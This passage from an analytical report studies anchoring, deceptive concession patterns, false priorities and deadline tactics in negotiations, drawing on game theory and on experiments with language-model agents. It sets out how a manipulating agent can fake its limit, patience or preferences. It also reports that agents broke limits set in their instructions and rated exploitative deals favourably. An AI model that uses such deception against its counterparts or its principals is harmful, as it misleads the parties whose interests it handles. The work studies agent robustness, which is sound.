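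Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment, in which only the buyer knew the demand, shows how misleading a pooled correlation can be. The following correlations between opening and final terms come from the 2,160 self-play negotiations that allowed messages:

| Who opened | Term | All negotiations | High-demand buyers | Low-demand buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer | Quantity | 0.911 | 0.349 | 0.310 |
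| Buyer | Payment | 0.862 | 0.687 | 0.628 |
| Seller | Quantity | 0.164 | 0.435 | 0.269 |
| Seller | Payment | 0.381 | 0.725 | 0.478 |

The 0.911 correlation in the first row overstates anchoring, because demand drove both the opening request and the final quantity. Buyers with high demand opened by asking for 77.8 units on average, buyers with low demand asked for 41.6, and both groups tended to end up with roughly what they needed. Among buyers with the same demand, the correlation falls to about a third.

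When sellers opened, pooling had the opposite effect and hid much of the relationship within each group, because the final quantity rose for some buyers and fell for others. Sellers had to guess at the demand, so they proposed about 60 units on average.

The payment correlations stay fairly high within each group, so they may partly reflect anchoring. But they combine nine models that behave very differently, and the total payment naturally rises with the quantity. A simpler comparison suggests that proposing first gave little advantage in this task. Buyers took 54.1% of the surplus when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second.

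### Did o3 win because it opened high?

Bergemann and colleagues' tournament of April 2026 pairs different models with each other, so it is closer to a contest between a manipulator and a target. The seller always posted the first price. The prompts advised every model to open aggressively and then make smaller and smaller concessions, so the results don't tell us how the models would bargain without coaching. Agents could send messages throughout. The figures below cover the items for which a bargaining zone existed:

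| Seller | Opening price as a multiple of cost | Seller's surplus share | Deals closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 3.04 | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.97 to 2.14 | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.97 to 2.14 | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.97 to 2.14 | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 49.6% | about 92% |

o3 opened far higher than any other seller, took the most surplus and closed the most deals. A buyer that had learned from the other four sellers to expect openings of about twice cost would have overestimated o3's cost by roughly half. The buyers also showed little sign of walking out in protest. The failure rate of 4.4% is far below the 32% that the seller in the earlier example could tolerate.

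An opening price of three times cost was less extreme than it sounds, however. Most of the items came from the classified-ads site Craigslist. For those items, Bergemann and colleagues treated half the posted price as the historical low and drew the seller's cost from 60% to 90% of that low, so the posted price averaged about 2.7 times cost. So o3 was probably asking for somewhat more than the posted price, while its rivals asked for less. The agents could also look up each item's historical price range, which gave buyers a better guide to its value than the opening offer did.

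Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show that a seller can do very well without an extreme opening, which complicates the view that o3's opening explains its success. Gemini opened at about the same multiple as the three weaker sellers and still took 72.6% of the surplus. It did so by conceding slowly, giving up 43% of its remaining margin per round compared with o3's 55%, but this left it with the lowest deal rate. The tournament included only five models that differ in many ways, so it cannot separate the effect of o3's opening from its skill in the rest of the negotiation.

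The seller's share of the surplus depends on the buyer. o3 took 88.4% of the surplus when it sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% when it sold to another copy of o3. The seller was the same, so the gap of about 21 percentage points must come from how the two buyers responded. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer.

The tournament also included 200 items for which the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so any deal would lose money for at least one side. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sellers accepted a price below their own cost in 11.5% of these negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers did so in 9.5%. Averaged over all opponents, o3 got sellers to accept a price below cost 5% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the next most effective buyer.

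Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to o3's aggressive anchoring, but o3 made its high opening offers as a seller, and here it was buying. As buyers, the models all made fairly similar first counter-offers, 34% to 40% below the seller's price, with Gemini 2.5 Pro making the deepest cut. o3 stood out as a buyer mainly because it conceded less than the other models, so its small concessions or its messages are more likely explanations. The sellers' failure is more serious than a poor split of the surplus because they broke limits set in their instructions.

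### Experiments that changed the opening

The effect of an opening price is easier to see when an experimenter chooses that price. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) had models bargain over a camera with an initial price of either $550 or $520. The models could talk as well as make offers.

| Buyer | Average price after $520 | Average price after $550 | Average price when the buyer opened |
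| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $432.1 | $444.6 | $422.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $455.4 | $470.2 | $434.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $476.0 | $481.4 | $485.6 |

Opening $30 higher raised the final price by about $5 to $15, or 18% to 49% of the difference. Oh and colleagues conclude that buyers do even better by making the first offer themselves. That was true for two of the three models, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more when it made the first offer. These models are now very old, and a $30 increase in the opening offer is not very extreme.

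In August 2025, Takenami, Huang and colleagues tested the tactic on a larger scale in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* They took 161 items from Craigslist listings and gave each side a target price. In the first condition, they gave the seller no advice about its opening offer. In the second, they told it to start above its target. In the third, they also warned the buyer about the tactic. Two copies of the same model negotiated in free text, 322 times in each condition.

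Their results are easiest to read as positions between the two targets. In this table, 0% means that the price equalled the buyer's target and 100% means that it equalled the seller's:

| Model on both sides | No advice | Seller told to open high | Buyer also warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

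The instruction moved the price by 26 to 44 percentage points. Warning the buyer reduced the effect in every case but never eliminated it. Takenami and colleagues note that Palm and Andersson (2021) likewise found that people who know about anchoring are still affected by it.

An agent's own report that a negotiation went well is a poor check on whether its opponent exploited it. GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers paid more when the seller opened high, yet they gave slightly higher scores on a satisfaction questionnaire. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. Without advice, the seller opened at $2,550 and they settled at $2,150. With advice, it opened at $2,750 and they settled at $2,450. The buyer paid $300 more but rated the process and the relationship higher, perhaps because it had talked the seller down from a higher price.

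The apartment result also shows a limit of the experiment. The opening offer rose by only $200, but the final price rose by $300. Telling a seller to open high probably changes how it argues and concedes as well as its first offer. The table measures the combined effect of these changes, and an offers-only protocol would remove the arguments.

### Does reasoning help?

If anchoring comes from hasty judgement, models that reason at length before they answer should resist it better. Takenami and colleagues tried this by changing the buyer and keeping the seller the same. They compared o1 with GPT-4o, and QwQ with Qwen2.5, the model from which its developers built it. The table shows how much the high-opening instruction raised the price, again as a percentage of the distance between the two targets:

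| Buyer | Rise without a warning | Rise with a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 22 points |
| o1 (reasoning) | 28 points | 14 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 29 points | 14 points |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 18 points | 0 points |

The high opening offer raised the price QwQ paid less than it raised Qwen2.5's, and it didn't raise QwQ's price at all after a warning. Without a warning, it raised o1's price as much as GPT-4o's, although o1 paid less than GPT-4o in every condition. These results suggest that reasoning helped both QwQ and o1 use a warning, but helped only QwQ without one. This fits the results better than Takenami and colleagues' broader conclusion that reasoning reduces anchoring.

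The evidence on newer models is indirect. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, and it had the highest correlation in Ríos and colleagues' games, but for the reasons given earlier, that correlation is weak evidence about bias. Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Extra effort shortened the negotiations but did not significantly change how the two sides divided the surplus. They did not vary the opening offer, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-5.2 is easy to anchor.

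### What a randomised first offer would show

A cleaner experiment would fix the seller's minimum price at 60 and the buyer's maximum at 100, allow no text, and randomly set the first ask to 110 or 180. The first ask would then not depend on the seller's cost or general toughness, so any systematic difference in the results must come from the first ask, provided that the experimenter counts failed negotiations as well as completed ones.

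*TERMS-Bench* already has much of this design. Its 13 models, which include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, bargain against a program that randomly varies how harshly it opens, and every model faces the same set of openings. The program chooses each move, and GPT-5.2 only puts it into words. The headline scores show which models bargain well, but they average over harsh and mild openings, so they don't show how much a harsh opening worsens each model's results.

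Even a randomised opening would not isolate the buyer's bias if the seller's later asks depended on its first one. The *TERMS-Bench* program makes each concession by closing part of the gap between its last price and its limit. Suppose a seller with a limit of 60 closes 30% of that gap each time:

| First ask | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 95.0 | 84.5 | 77.2 | 72.0 |
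| 180 | 144.0 | 118.8 | 101.2 | 88.8 |

A buyer that ignored the opening and accepted the fifth ask would still pay 16.8 more after the high opening. The total should include this loss to the buyer's owner. But the loss comes from the seller's later prices, so teaching the buyer to disregard the first number would not prevent it.

An experiment to isolate the effect of the first ask would need the seller to make the same sequence of asks from round 2 onwards in both groups. The experimenter could then truthfully tell half of the buyers that the first ask was chosen at random, so they would have no reason to infer anything about the seller's cost from it. If those buyers still offered more after a first ask of 180 than after one of 110, they would be adjusting too little from the first ask, and better information about how sellers usually open would not correct this.

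## How can a sequence of offers give a false picture of the sender's limit?

A buyer that ignores the opening price can still draw a false conclusion from the prices that follow. Suppose a seller whose real limit is 60 asks 130, 110, 100, 95 and then 92.5. Its concessions are 20, 10, 5 and 2.5, each half the one before. If the pattern continued forever, the remaining concessions would add up to another 2.5, so the buyer infers that the seller's limit is 90.

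The buyer's own limit is 100, so it now believes that the bargaining zone runs from 90 to 100. A price of 92.5 looks excellent because it would give the buyer three quarters of that zone, so the buyer accepts. It actually gets just under 19% of the real zone.

The extrapolation gives the right answer for sellers that close a fixed fraction of the gap to their limit each round, as the *TERMS-Bench* program does. A seller with a real limit of 90 that opened at 130 and closed half the gap each round would send exactly these five numbers. The manipulator only has to run the same rule with a false limit, so the buyer cannot tell the two sellers apart from their asks. They differ only in what they would do if the buyer held out for 85. The honest seller would have to leave, while the manipulator would still gain 25 by accepting.

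### Shrinking concessions and people

The tactic works on people. *The Impact of Concession Patterns on Negotiations* (Tey, Schaerer and colleagues, 2021) reports seven studies with 2,311 participants. People who received shrinking concessions made less ambitious counter-offers than those who received other patterns. They also overestimated the other side's limit, which is the mistake the buyer makes above.

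In INSEAD Knowledge's *Negotiators Should Decrease Concessions Across Rounds*, researchers describe their study of MBA students who bargained with a scripted landlord over a flat advertised at $1,500 a month. The landlord lowered the rent in equal steps for some students, to $1,400, $1,300 and $1,200, and in shrinking steps for others, to $1,300, $1,225 and $1,200. The students then made a final offer, which averaged $811 after equal concessions and $879 after shrinking ones. The pattern alone therefore raised the average offer by $68, about a sixth of the gap between $811 and the landlord's $1,200.

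The steepness of the pattern matters too. In a study with a $1,500 second-hand laptop, buyers' average last offers were:

| Seller's three concessions | Buyers' average last offer |
| --- | --- |
| Equal | $909 |
| One huge, then tiny ones | $937 |
| Shrinking slowly | $957 |
| Shrinking at a moderate pace | $975 |

A pattern of shrinking concessions works only if the buyer notices it. But if the first cut is enormous, the original price looks like a fluke and the later small cuts look like a trick. The effect also grew when the shrinking concessions continued for more rounds, which a ten-round protocol allows.

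A third study found a much bigger gap, but it is weaker evidence about shrinking steps because the recruiters also differed in how many concessions they made. Job candidates asked for $23,650 on average when the recruiter raised a signing bonus from $20,000 to $23,000 in three shrinking steps, and $28,161 when the recruiter went to $23,000 in one step. A candidate who has seen only one concession may reasonably expect another.

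Most of these figures are counter-offers, not final prices, although one of the seven studies did find worse deals. Labelling the last offer a "bottom line" strengthened the effect, but the scripted sellers' prices also had an effect on their own, which an offers-only protocol does not remove. Participants who had thought of a target before the negotiation kept to their ambitions.

Few people use the tactic unprompted. When the researchers asked 150 experienced professionals to plan four rounds of concessions, 40% chose equal steps and only 6% chose shrinking ones. A program can follow any schedule, so the tactic's rarity among people offers no protection against software.

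### When should a buyer believe the signal?

A buyer can learn about a seller's limit from a signal only if a seller with a low limit loses more by sending it than a seller with a high limit does. A seller with a high limit has little to gain from a sale, so it loses little by waiting for one.

Suppose each round of delay destroys 10% of the seller's gain from a deal, and the seller hopes to sell at 95. A seller with a limit of 60 stands to gain 35 and loses 3.5 in the first round of waiting, while a seller with a limit of 90 stands to gain 5 and loses only 0.5. Economists call this difference the single-crossing property. An asking price doesn't have this property by itself, because either seller can ask for 92.5 without losing anything. It becomes informative about the seller's limit only if asking for so much delays the deal or risks losing it.

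*Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987) analyzes bargaining in which people choose how long to wait before they reply. Strong bargainers wait longer to prove that they are strong. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) extends this analysis to cases where neither side knows the other's limit.

In Cramton's equilibrium, a negotiation involves at most two offers. Both sides begin by saying nothing. As the silence goes on, each expects less from a deal, because a counterpart with a lot to gain would already have made an offer. Eventually one side makes an offer, and the timing reveals its limit. The other side either accepts at once or waits long enough to show that it is strong, and then makes a counter-offer that the first side accepts.

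Cramton's formula gives the length of the second wait. Suppose the buyer has revealed its limit of 100, any seller with a limit below 60 would have accepted its offer, and replies can be almost instant. For the buyer to believe that the seller's limit is s, the seller has to wait until only this fraction of the deal's value is left:

value left = (100 − s) / (100 − 60)

The two sides then trade halfway between s and 100. The formula produces these results:

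| Limit the seller signals | Value left after the wait | Price | Gain if its limit is really 60 | Gain if the signal is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 100% | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 70 | 75% | 85 | 18.75 | 11.25 |
| 80 | 50% | 90 | 15 | 5 |
| 90 | 25% | 95 | 8.75 | 1.25 |

A seller with a limit of 60 does best by not waiting. It could get a price of 95 by imitating the strongest seller in the table, but it would lose more from the delay than it gained from the higher price. The seller whose limit really is 90 keeps a gain of only 1.25 after the delay. Signalling a limit of 80 would be worse, because it would then sell at 90 and gain nothing. Buyers in this equilibrium are right to infer a seller's limit from how long it waits, but strong sellers lose much of their gain by waiting long enough to be believed.

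Cramton points out that the game has a continuum of other equilibria, so this one describes a way rational bargainers could behave and doesn't predict what they will do. The equilibrium also requires a rule that nobody can revise an offer until the other side has replied, which alternating-offer protocols already have.

### What if waiting is almost free?

In this model, a seller's delay convinces the buyer only through the value the seller gives up by waiting. If a deal loses 5% of its value a year, a seller has to wait almost 28 years to destroy three quarters of it. A software agent selling something that keeps its value can't prove anything by pausing for a minute. The running example has no penalty for delay, so a seller loses nothing by asking 95 eight times in a row. A buyer that takes this as proof of a high limit is mistakenly treating the program's time as valuable, as a person's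 would be.

Some protocols fix the interval between offers, so agents can't choose how long to wait. Cramton describes earlier results for such protocols when only one side's limit is secret and the interval is very short. In a large class of equilibria, the side whose limit is known concedes almost immediately to roughly the terms it would offer the strongest opponent it could profitably trade with. A seller with a secret limit then gets the benefit of looking strong without having to signal anything.

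Waiting can also be cheap for one side only. Cramton (1991), in *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs*, adds a running cost of negotiation, such as the hourly fee of whoever is conducting it. If both sides know each other's limits and can reply almost instantly, the seller's surplus share is

½ × (1 + (buyer's running cost − seller's running cost) / discount rate)

with the running costs measured as fractions of the total gain. Suppose the discount rate is 10% a month, the buyer is a person whose time costs 6% of the gain a month, and the seller is a program that costs nothing to run. The seller gets 80%. If the difference in running costs exceeds the discount rate, the cheaper side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. None of this requires deception, but it gives a manipulator a reason to look cheaper to run than it is.

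### Pretending to be stubborn

An agent can also mislead its counterpart about how flexible it is. Some sellers would gain from a price of 80 but have instructions never to go below 95. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) showed how a small chance of meeting such a stubborn seller gives flexible sellers a reason to imitate one.

Suppose the seller demands 95 and the buyer insists on paying 80. Each is truly stubborn with a probability of 5%, and a deal loses value at a rate of 10% a day. What follows is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in:

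1. Either side can concede now. The buyer would then get 5 (100 − 95) and the seller would get 20 (80 − 60).
2. Waiting costs the buyer 0.5 a day and the seller 2 a day. It pays only if the other side might concede in the meantime, which would be worth an extra 15.
3. In equilibrium, each side concedes just often enough to make the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. The seller therefore concedes at a rate of 0.5/15, or 3.3% a day, and the buyer at 2/15, or 13.3% a day.
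4. Only flexible bargainers concede. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be truly stubborn. At these rates, every flexible buyer would have given in by day 22 and every flexible seller by day 90.
5. Those two dates have to coincide. If the seller knew on day 22 that the buyer was stubborn, a flexible seller would give in immediately. A flexible buyer would see this coming and hold out a little longer instead of conceding just before.
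6. The side that is slower to build its reputation, here the seller, has to make up the difference by sometimes conceding at the very start.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006) gives a formula for the chance of that early concession. For this seller it is 1 − 0.05^0.75, or 89%, so the greedy demand fails badly. It would leave the buyer only 5, which gives the buyer little reason to hurry, and the seller's stubbornness takes a long time to become convincing.

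The result reverses if the seller is ten times as patient as the buyer:

| | Both lose 10% a day | Seller loses 1%, buyer 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller's concession rate | 3.3% a day | 3.3% a day |
| Buyer's concession rate | 13.3% a day | 1.3% a day |
| Days until every flexible seller would have conceded | 90 | 90 |
| Days until every flexible buyer would have conceded | 22 | 225 |
| Concession at the start | Seller, 89% of the time | Buyer, 83% of the time |
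| Flexible seller's expected gain | 20 | 32.5 |

The seller now usually gets 95 immediately. If both sides became ten times as patient, the seller's result would return to the one in the first column, but the fight would last ten times as long. Being patient is therefore an advantage in this model only when the other side is impatient. If delay hurts neither side, neither has a reason to concede in this model, and only a deadline could force a decision.

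Abreu and Gul also show that delay disappears as truly stubborn negotiators become very rare. In that limit, if each side could imitate many different stubborn demands, each side's share of the surplus is inversely proportional to its discount rate, so the patient seller above would get ten elevenths.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the theory in a laboratory. They matched some participants with computers that made a fixed demand and never conceded. Participants knew how likely this was but not whether it had happened to them. Many copied the computers' demand, as the theory predicts, but they made aggressive demands more often and held out for longer than it predicts. Embrey and colleagues think the theory is most useful when people understand the source of the stubbornness. Automated markets may fit that description well, because some agents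 in them really do use a fixed price.

Stubbornness looks less profitable on eBay. *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining* (Send and Serena, 2022) examined about 6.7 million negotiations in which a buyer made an offer and the seller answered with a price. In 1.3% of them, the seller repeated its original price. Those negotiations were less likely to end in a deal, and when they did, the final price was not significantly different. Sellers chose when to insist, so the figures don't show whether insistence caused these outcomes. Sellers who had insisted with other buyers were more likely to insist again, so a seller's history can reveal more about its flexibility than one sequence of offers.

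### Round and precise prices

Even the digits of a price can be a signal. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) studied millions of negotiations in eBay's Best Offer system. Items listed at multiples of $100 attracted offers 8% to 12% lower than did items listed at nearby precise prices. The round-priced items were also 15% to 25% more likely to sell.

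Sellers who use round prices may simply have worse goods. To check this, Backus and colleagues looked at British listings that also appeared on the American site. A British buyer sees a round price such as £100, but an American sees it converted into dollars, usually as a precise figure. The two groups responded differently, which indicated that roundness itself had an effect.

A round price tells buyers that the seller is willing to come down. Some sellers accept lower offers in return for a better chance of selling. Suppose a precise listing would sell for 100, while a round one would sell for 90 but be 20% more likely to sell. The round listing is better for the seller if

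1.2 × (90 − limit) > 100 − limit

which is true when the limit is below 40. Sellers with low limits then choose round prices and sellers with high limits choose precise ones, so buyers can learn something real from the digits. Consistent with this, the sellers who chose round prices were more likely to accept a given offer and made milder counter-offers when they refused. Buyers reveal something as well: those who opened with a round offer met tougher sellers.

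The signal works on eBay because a precise price makes buyers less likely to look at the listing and the item less likely to sell. When two agents are already negotiating, the buyer has already turned up. Unless precise asks also make breakdown more likely, a manipulator loses nothing by asking 92.5 instead of 90, so the extra digit shouldn't persuade the buyer of anything.

### False priorities

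When an offer covers more than one issue, an agent can also misrepresent what it cares about by pretending to want something, then giving it up in return for a concession.

Suppose the seller and buyer are negotiating a price and a delivery month. For June delivery, their limits are 60 and 100, as before. The buyer would pay 12 more for March delivery. The seller also prefers March, which would save it 6 in storage, so the limits for March are 54 and 112. If both sides knew this, they could agree on March at 83 and gain 29 each.

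Instead, the seller opens by offering June, and asks 10 more whenever it offers March. The buyer concludes that early delivery costs the seller 10 and that the seller's limit for March is 70. Splitting the difference between 70 and 112 gives a price of 91. The seller appears to have given up June as a favour, and the buyer thinks they have gained 21 each, when the seller has in fact gained 37.

How far the seller can push this depends on how much the buyer values March:

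| What March appears to do for the seller | Deal | Seller's real gain | Buyer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save it 6 (true) | March at 83 | 29 | 29 |
| Make no difference | March at 86 | 32 | 26 |
| Cost it 10 | March at 91 | 37 | 21 |
| Cost it 13 | June at 80 | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, the seller exaggerates the cost of March too much. The buyer now thinks March costs the seller more than it is worth to the buyer, so it sensibly proposes June. Both sides lose 9 compared with the honest deal.

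O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, studied negotiations that included an issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome. Participants misrepresented their interest in that issue in 28% of negotiations, and this led to favourable results for them. Some claimed the opposite preference, like the seller that charges extra for March. Others just hid their interest when the other side proposed what they wanted. In a structured offer protocol, a seller can hide its interest without making a false offer. If the buyer proposes March first, the seller can keep March in its counteroffers and haggle over the price as though the month made no difference to it.

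Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game*, describe the tactic as a way for an agent to win while seeming nice. Nazari and Gratch, in *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, say its users gain disproportionate rewards while seeming honest and fair. This appearance of fairness makes the tactic hard for the buyer's owner to catch. The deal at 91 passes a fairness check that uses the buyer's own estimates, because the manipulation has distorted those estimates.

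If offers include a quantity, the sender can also signal through the quantity it proposes. *Signaling bargaining power* (Bac, 2000) shows in a model that a strong buyer can reveal its strength by asking for only part of the good, provided it would naturally consume the good more slowly than a weak buyer. The strong buyer may lose nothing by making such an offer. For durable goods and patient bargainers, delay is the signal instead. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, high-demand buyers ended up with quantities 7.1% below the efficient level. Some of them may have ordered less to look like low-demand buyers, but poor arithmetic could also explain the shortfall.

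### Do false price signals work on language models?

None of the experiments described so far isolates deliberate false signalling against a language model in a negotiation where the parties exchange only numbers. Deng and colleagues recorded a Gemini 1.0 Ultra seller using prices to mislead a copy of itself, but they did not compare its results with those of an honest seller.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced *TERMS-Bench*, also tested how well each model could estimate its counterpart's hidden limit, urgency and general stance from its prices and messages. In some versions, the counterpart's messages were a poor guide to its stance. The misleading cues affected the wording but not the prices, so the benchmark tests resistance to misleading words more directly than resistance to misleading offers.

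Liang and Xu measured how much an agent gains when its counterpart believes the agent is patient. They multiplied each side's profit by a discount factor for every round after the first. A deal in round 3 was worth 81% of the same deal in round 1 with a factor of 0.9, and 16% with a factor of 0.4. Both agents' prompts included both factors, and the agents could send messages.

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's surplus share | Share in equilibrium |
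| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 70.9% | about 91% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 40.2% | about 13% |

The patient side did much better, though by less than theory predicts. The experiment's four main factors were patience, the model's capability tier, the buyer's demand and who made the first offer; the model's provider was not one of them. Together, the four explained only 15% of the variation in surplus shares, and patience accounted for 90% of what they explained.

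These results show how much an agent benefits from being believed patient, but not whether a lie about patience would succeed, because both agents received the discount factors as facts. Liang and Xu came closer to testing this. They supposed that a firm's real discount factor was 0.7 and compared different factors that it might write into its agent's prompt. Writing 0.9 gave the best average result for seven of the nine models as sellers, but for only three as buyers. However, the counterpart had no opportunity to doubt the number. Under a structured offer protocol with no field for patience, a manipulator would have to suggest patience by conceding slowly, and the target might not be convinced.

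When Liang and Xu removed discounting, so that delay no longer reduced the value of a deal, the average negotiation lengthened only from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, out of a possible ten. Both sides were copies of the same model, so neither faced an opponent that would hold out until the last round. In theory, high-demand buyers should pose as low-demand ones most often when buyers are impatient, but the models did this least often when buyers were impatient.

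## How does deadline brinkmanship work without threats?

An opponent that holds out until the last round can threaten the other side without words. Suppose the seller asks 95 in round 2 and again in round 3. The buyer loses nothing by refusing, because it still has seven rounds to get a better price. If the seller is still asking 95 when the buyer has only one reply left, both sides know that the buyer must accept 95 or get no deal, because the protocol then ends the talks.

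Silence can have the same effect when the parties negotiate against a clock and either side may send an offer at any time. The seller can leave the buyer's offer of 80 unanswered and wait for the buyer to get nervous and raise it.

### Who makes the final offer?

In the running example, the seller's limit is 60, the buyer's is 100, and the buyer makes the final offer in round 10. Suppose for now that each side knows the other's limit and prefers any gain to none. We can then work backwards:

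1. In round 10, the buyer offers 61. The seller can gain 1 or nothing, so it accepts.
2. The buyer knows this in advance, so it refuses any earlier ask above 61.
3. The seller therefore gains 1 at most, whatever it asked in the first nine rounds.

So a seller gains nothing by stalling against this buyer. If the seller had the last move instead, it would ask 99 and the buyer would accept, shifting 38 of the 40 available from the buyer to the seller. By the test given earlier, this is hard bargaining rather than manipulation, because the final offer works just as well on a target that understands it.

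Private limits make the last move less valuable. If the buyer thinks the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200, its best final offer is 50, which has a 25% chance of being accepted and would gain the buyer 50. The seller's limit is 60, so it refuses and there is no deal. The earlier rounds would normally give the buyer a better idea of the seller's limit, but the seller has reason to distort that evidence.

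### The risk of refusal

Working backwards also assumes that the responder will accept a tiny gain, and people often won't. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. In experiments, responders usually end up with a share much closer to half than to the minimum.

Suppose the seller has the last move and the buyer has just offered 80. The seller can accept and gain 20. If it asks for 95 instead, its counter-offer cancels the 80, and it gains either 35 or nothing. Holding out pays only if the buyer accepts with a probability above 20/35, or about 57%. Other final asks give these thresholds:

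| Seller's final ask | Acceptance needed | What the buyer gives up by refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | 80% | 15 |
| 90 | 67% | 10 |
| 95 | 57% | 5 |
| 99 | 51% | 1 |

A greedier ask can be worth making even with a lower chance of acceptance, but the buyer also loses less by refusing it. A buyer that cares at all about fairness, or that has instructions to refuse very small gains, is most likely to refuse the ask of 99.

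The threshold also depends on what the buyer has already offered. If its last offer was 70, the seller gives up only 10 by holding out for 95, so a 29% chance of acceptance is enough. A buyer that keeps its offers low until the end therefore gives the seller more reason to hold out.

### Commitment without words

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom to concede. He defined negotiation as a "struggle to establish commitments to favourable bargaining positions" (quoted in Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina, *Commitment and choice of partner in a negotiation with a deadline*, 2002).

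Suppose the seller signs a contract to pay a third party 40 if it ever sells below 95. A sale at 80 would now leave the seller 20 worse off than no sale, so the buyer really faces a choice between paying 95 and getting no deal. The contract helps the seller only if the buyer learns of it before making a commitment of its own. If the buyer has already bound itself to pay no more than 65, there will be no deal.

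Under a structured offer protocol, the seller has no field for showing the buyer a contract that prevents it from lowering its price, but timing can have the same effect. If an ask arrives when the buyer has just enough time to accept it, the seller has no time to make a lower one, even if it wants to.

The option to leave can also work as a deadline. Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, models a bargainer who threatens both to stop conceding and to walk out. The threats are credible because some bargainers are obstinate and others can imitate them. When only one side can end the talks this way, it gains bargaining power.

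In the previous section's model of stubbornness, a patient seller usually got its way against an impatient buyer. A deadline can remove that advantage. In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, rational agents copy the fixed demands of stubborn ones and risk running out of time when they are unsure exactly when the deadline will arrive. As stubborn agents become very rare, the result approaches the Nash bargaining solution, regardless of how patient each side is. This solution is the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which is 80 in the running example. An impatient target may therefore do better with a deadline than without one.

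### Secret deadlines

So far both sides have faced the same deadline. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) analysed two software agents dividing a surplus, each with a firm deadline unknown to the other. Either agent may make or accept an offer at any moment. In the only equilibrium outcome, both wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent facing it concedes everything.

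Suppose the seller must finish by day 6 and the buyer by day 9. If the seller proposes 80 on day 2, the buyer can infer that the seller is short of time, because a seller with plenty of time would have waited for the buyer to give in. So the buyer should wait. If the buyer accepts 80 instead, the seller learns that it could have got more by waiting. Neither side can therefore safely propose or accept a compromise, and on day 6 the seller gives up the whole surplus.

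In this model, an agent's payoff usually depends only on whether it can wait longer than its opponent, and its patience and attitude to risk make no difference. An agent with a secret deadline and a steep Boulware rule behaves much like the agents in the model, so such a rule is less foolish than it looks.

### Offers that arrive late

A manipulator that plans to make its final ask at the last possible moment needs precise control over when the ask arrives. Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, modeled bargaining without that control. Both sides face a common deadline and may postpone their offers, but each offer arrives after a random delay, with every length up to some maximum equally likely.

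The seller has no safe moment to issue an ultimatum. Suppose the maximum delay is 10 seconds. A final ask sent with 2 seconds left has only a 20% chance of arriving in time. An ask sent with 10 seconds left is sure to arrive, but it may arrive after only 3 seconds, leaving the buyer 7 seconds and a 70% chance of getting a counter-offer back in time.

In Ma and Manove's equilibrium, both sides stall at first, then make and reject offers. Any agreement comes late, and sometimes they miss the deadline. The expected division is close to even, so random delays largely remove the last mover's advantage, but also cause some deals to fail.

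### Refusals that bind

Agents may also put off agreement because refusing an offer restricts what they can accept later. *Deadline effects and inefficient delay in bargaining with endogenous commitment* (Fershtman and Seidmann, 1993) assumes that a player who rejects an offer can never accept a worse one. If the players lose little by waiting, they then reach no agreement until the deadline, even though neither has private information.

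Calabuig and colleagues set out a simple version in which the buyer makes all the offers until the last round, when a coin toss decides who makes the final one. Ignore the cost of delay and suppose that the buyer offers 80 in the round before last. If the seller refuses, it can never take less than 80. The coin toss then gives one of two results:

- The seller makes the final offer and sells at 100.
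- The buyer makes the final offer and has to pay at least 80.

The seller can therefore expect an average price of 90 by refusing, so it refuses. The same reasoning applies to any early offer p below 100, because refusing it leads to an average price of (100 + p)/2, which is higher than p. Every serious offer only raises the seller's minimum, so the buyer does better to offer nothing worthwhile and wait for the coin toss, which sets the price at 60 or 100.

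The average of those two prices is 80, which is what the seller could expect without the commitment, so the seller's refusals gain it nothing and delay the deal. If a deal loses enough value with each round, the buyer will pay to settle early. For that to happen in the round before last, the loss would have to exceed about 24%.

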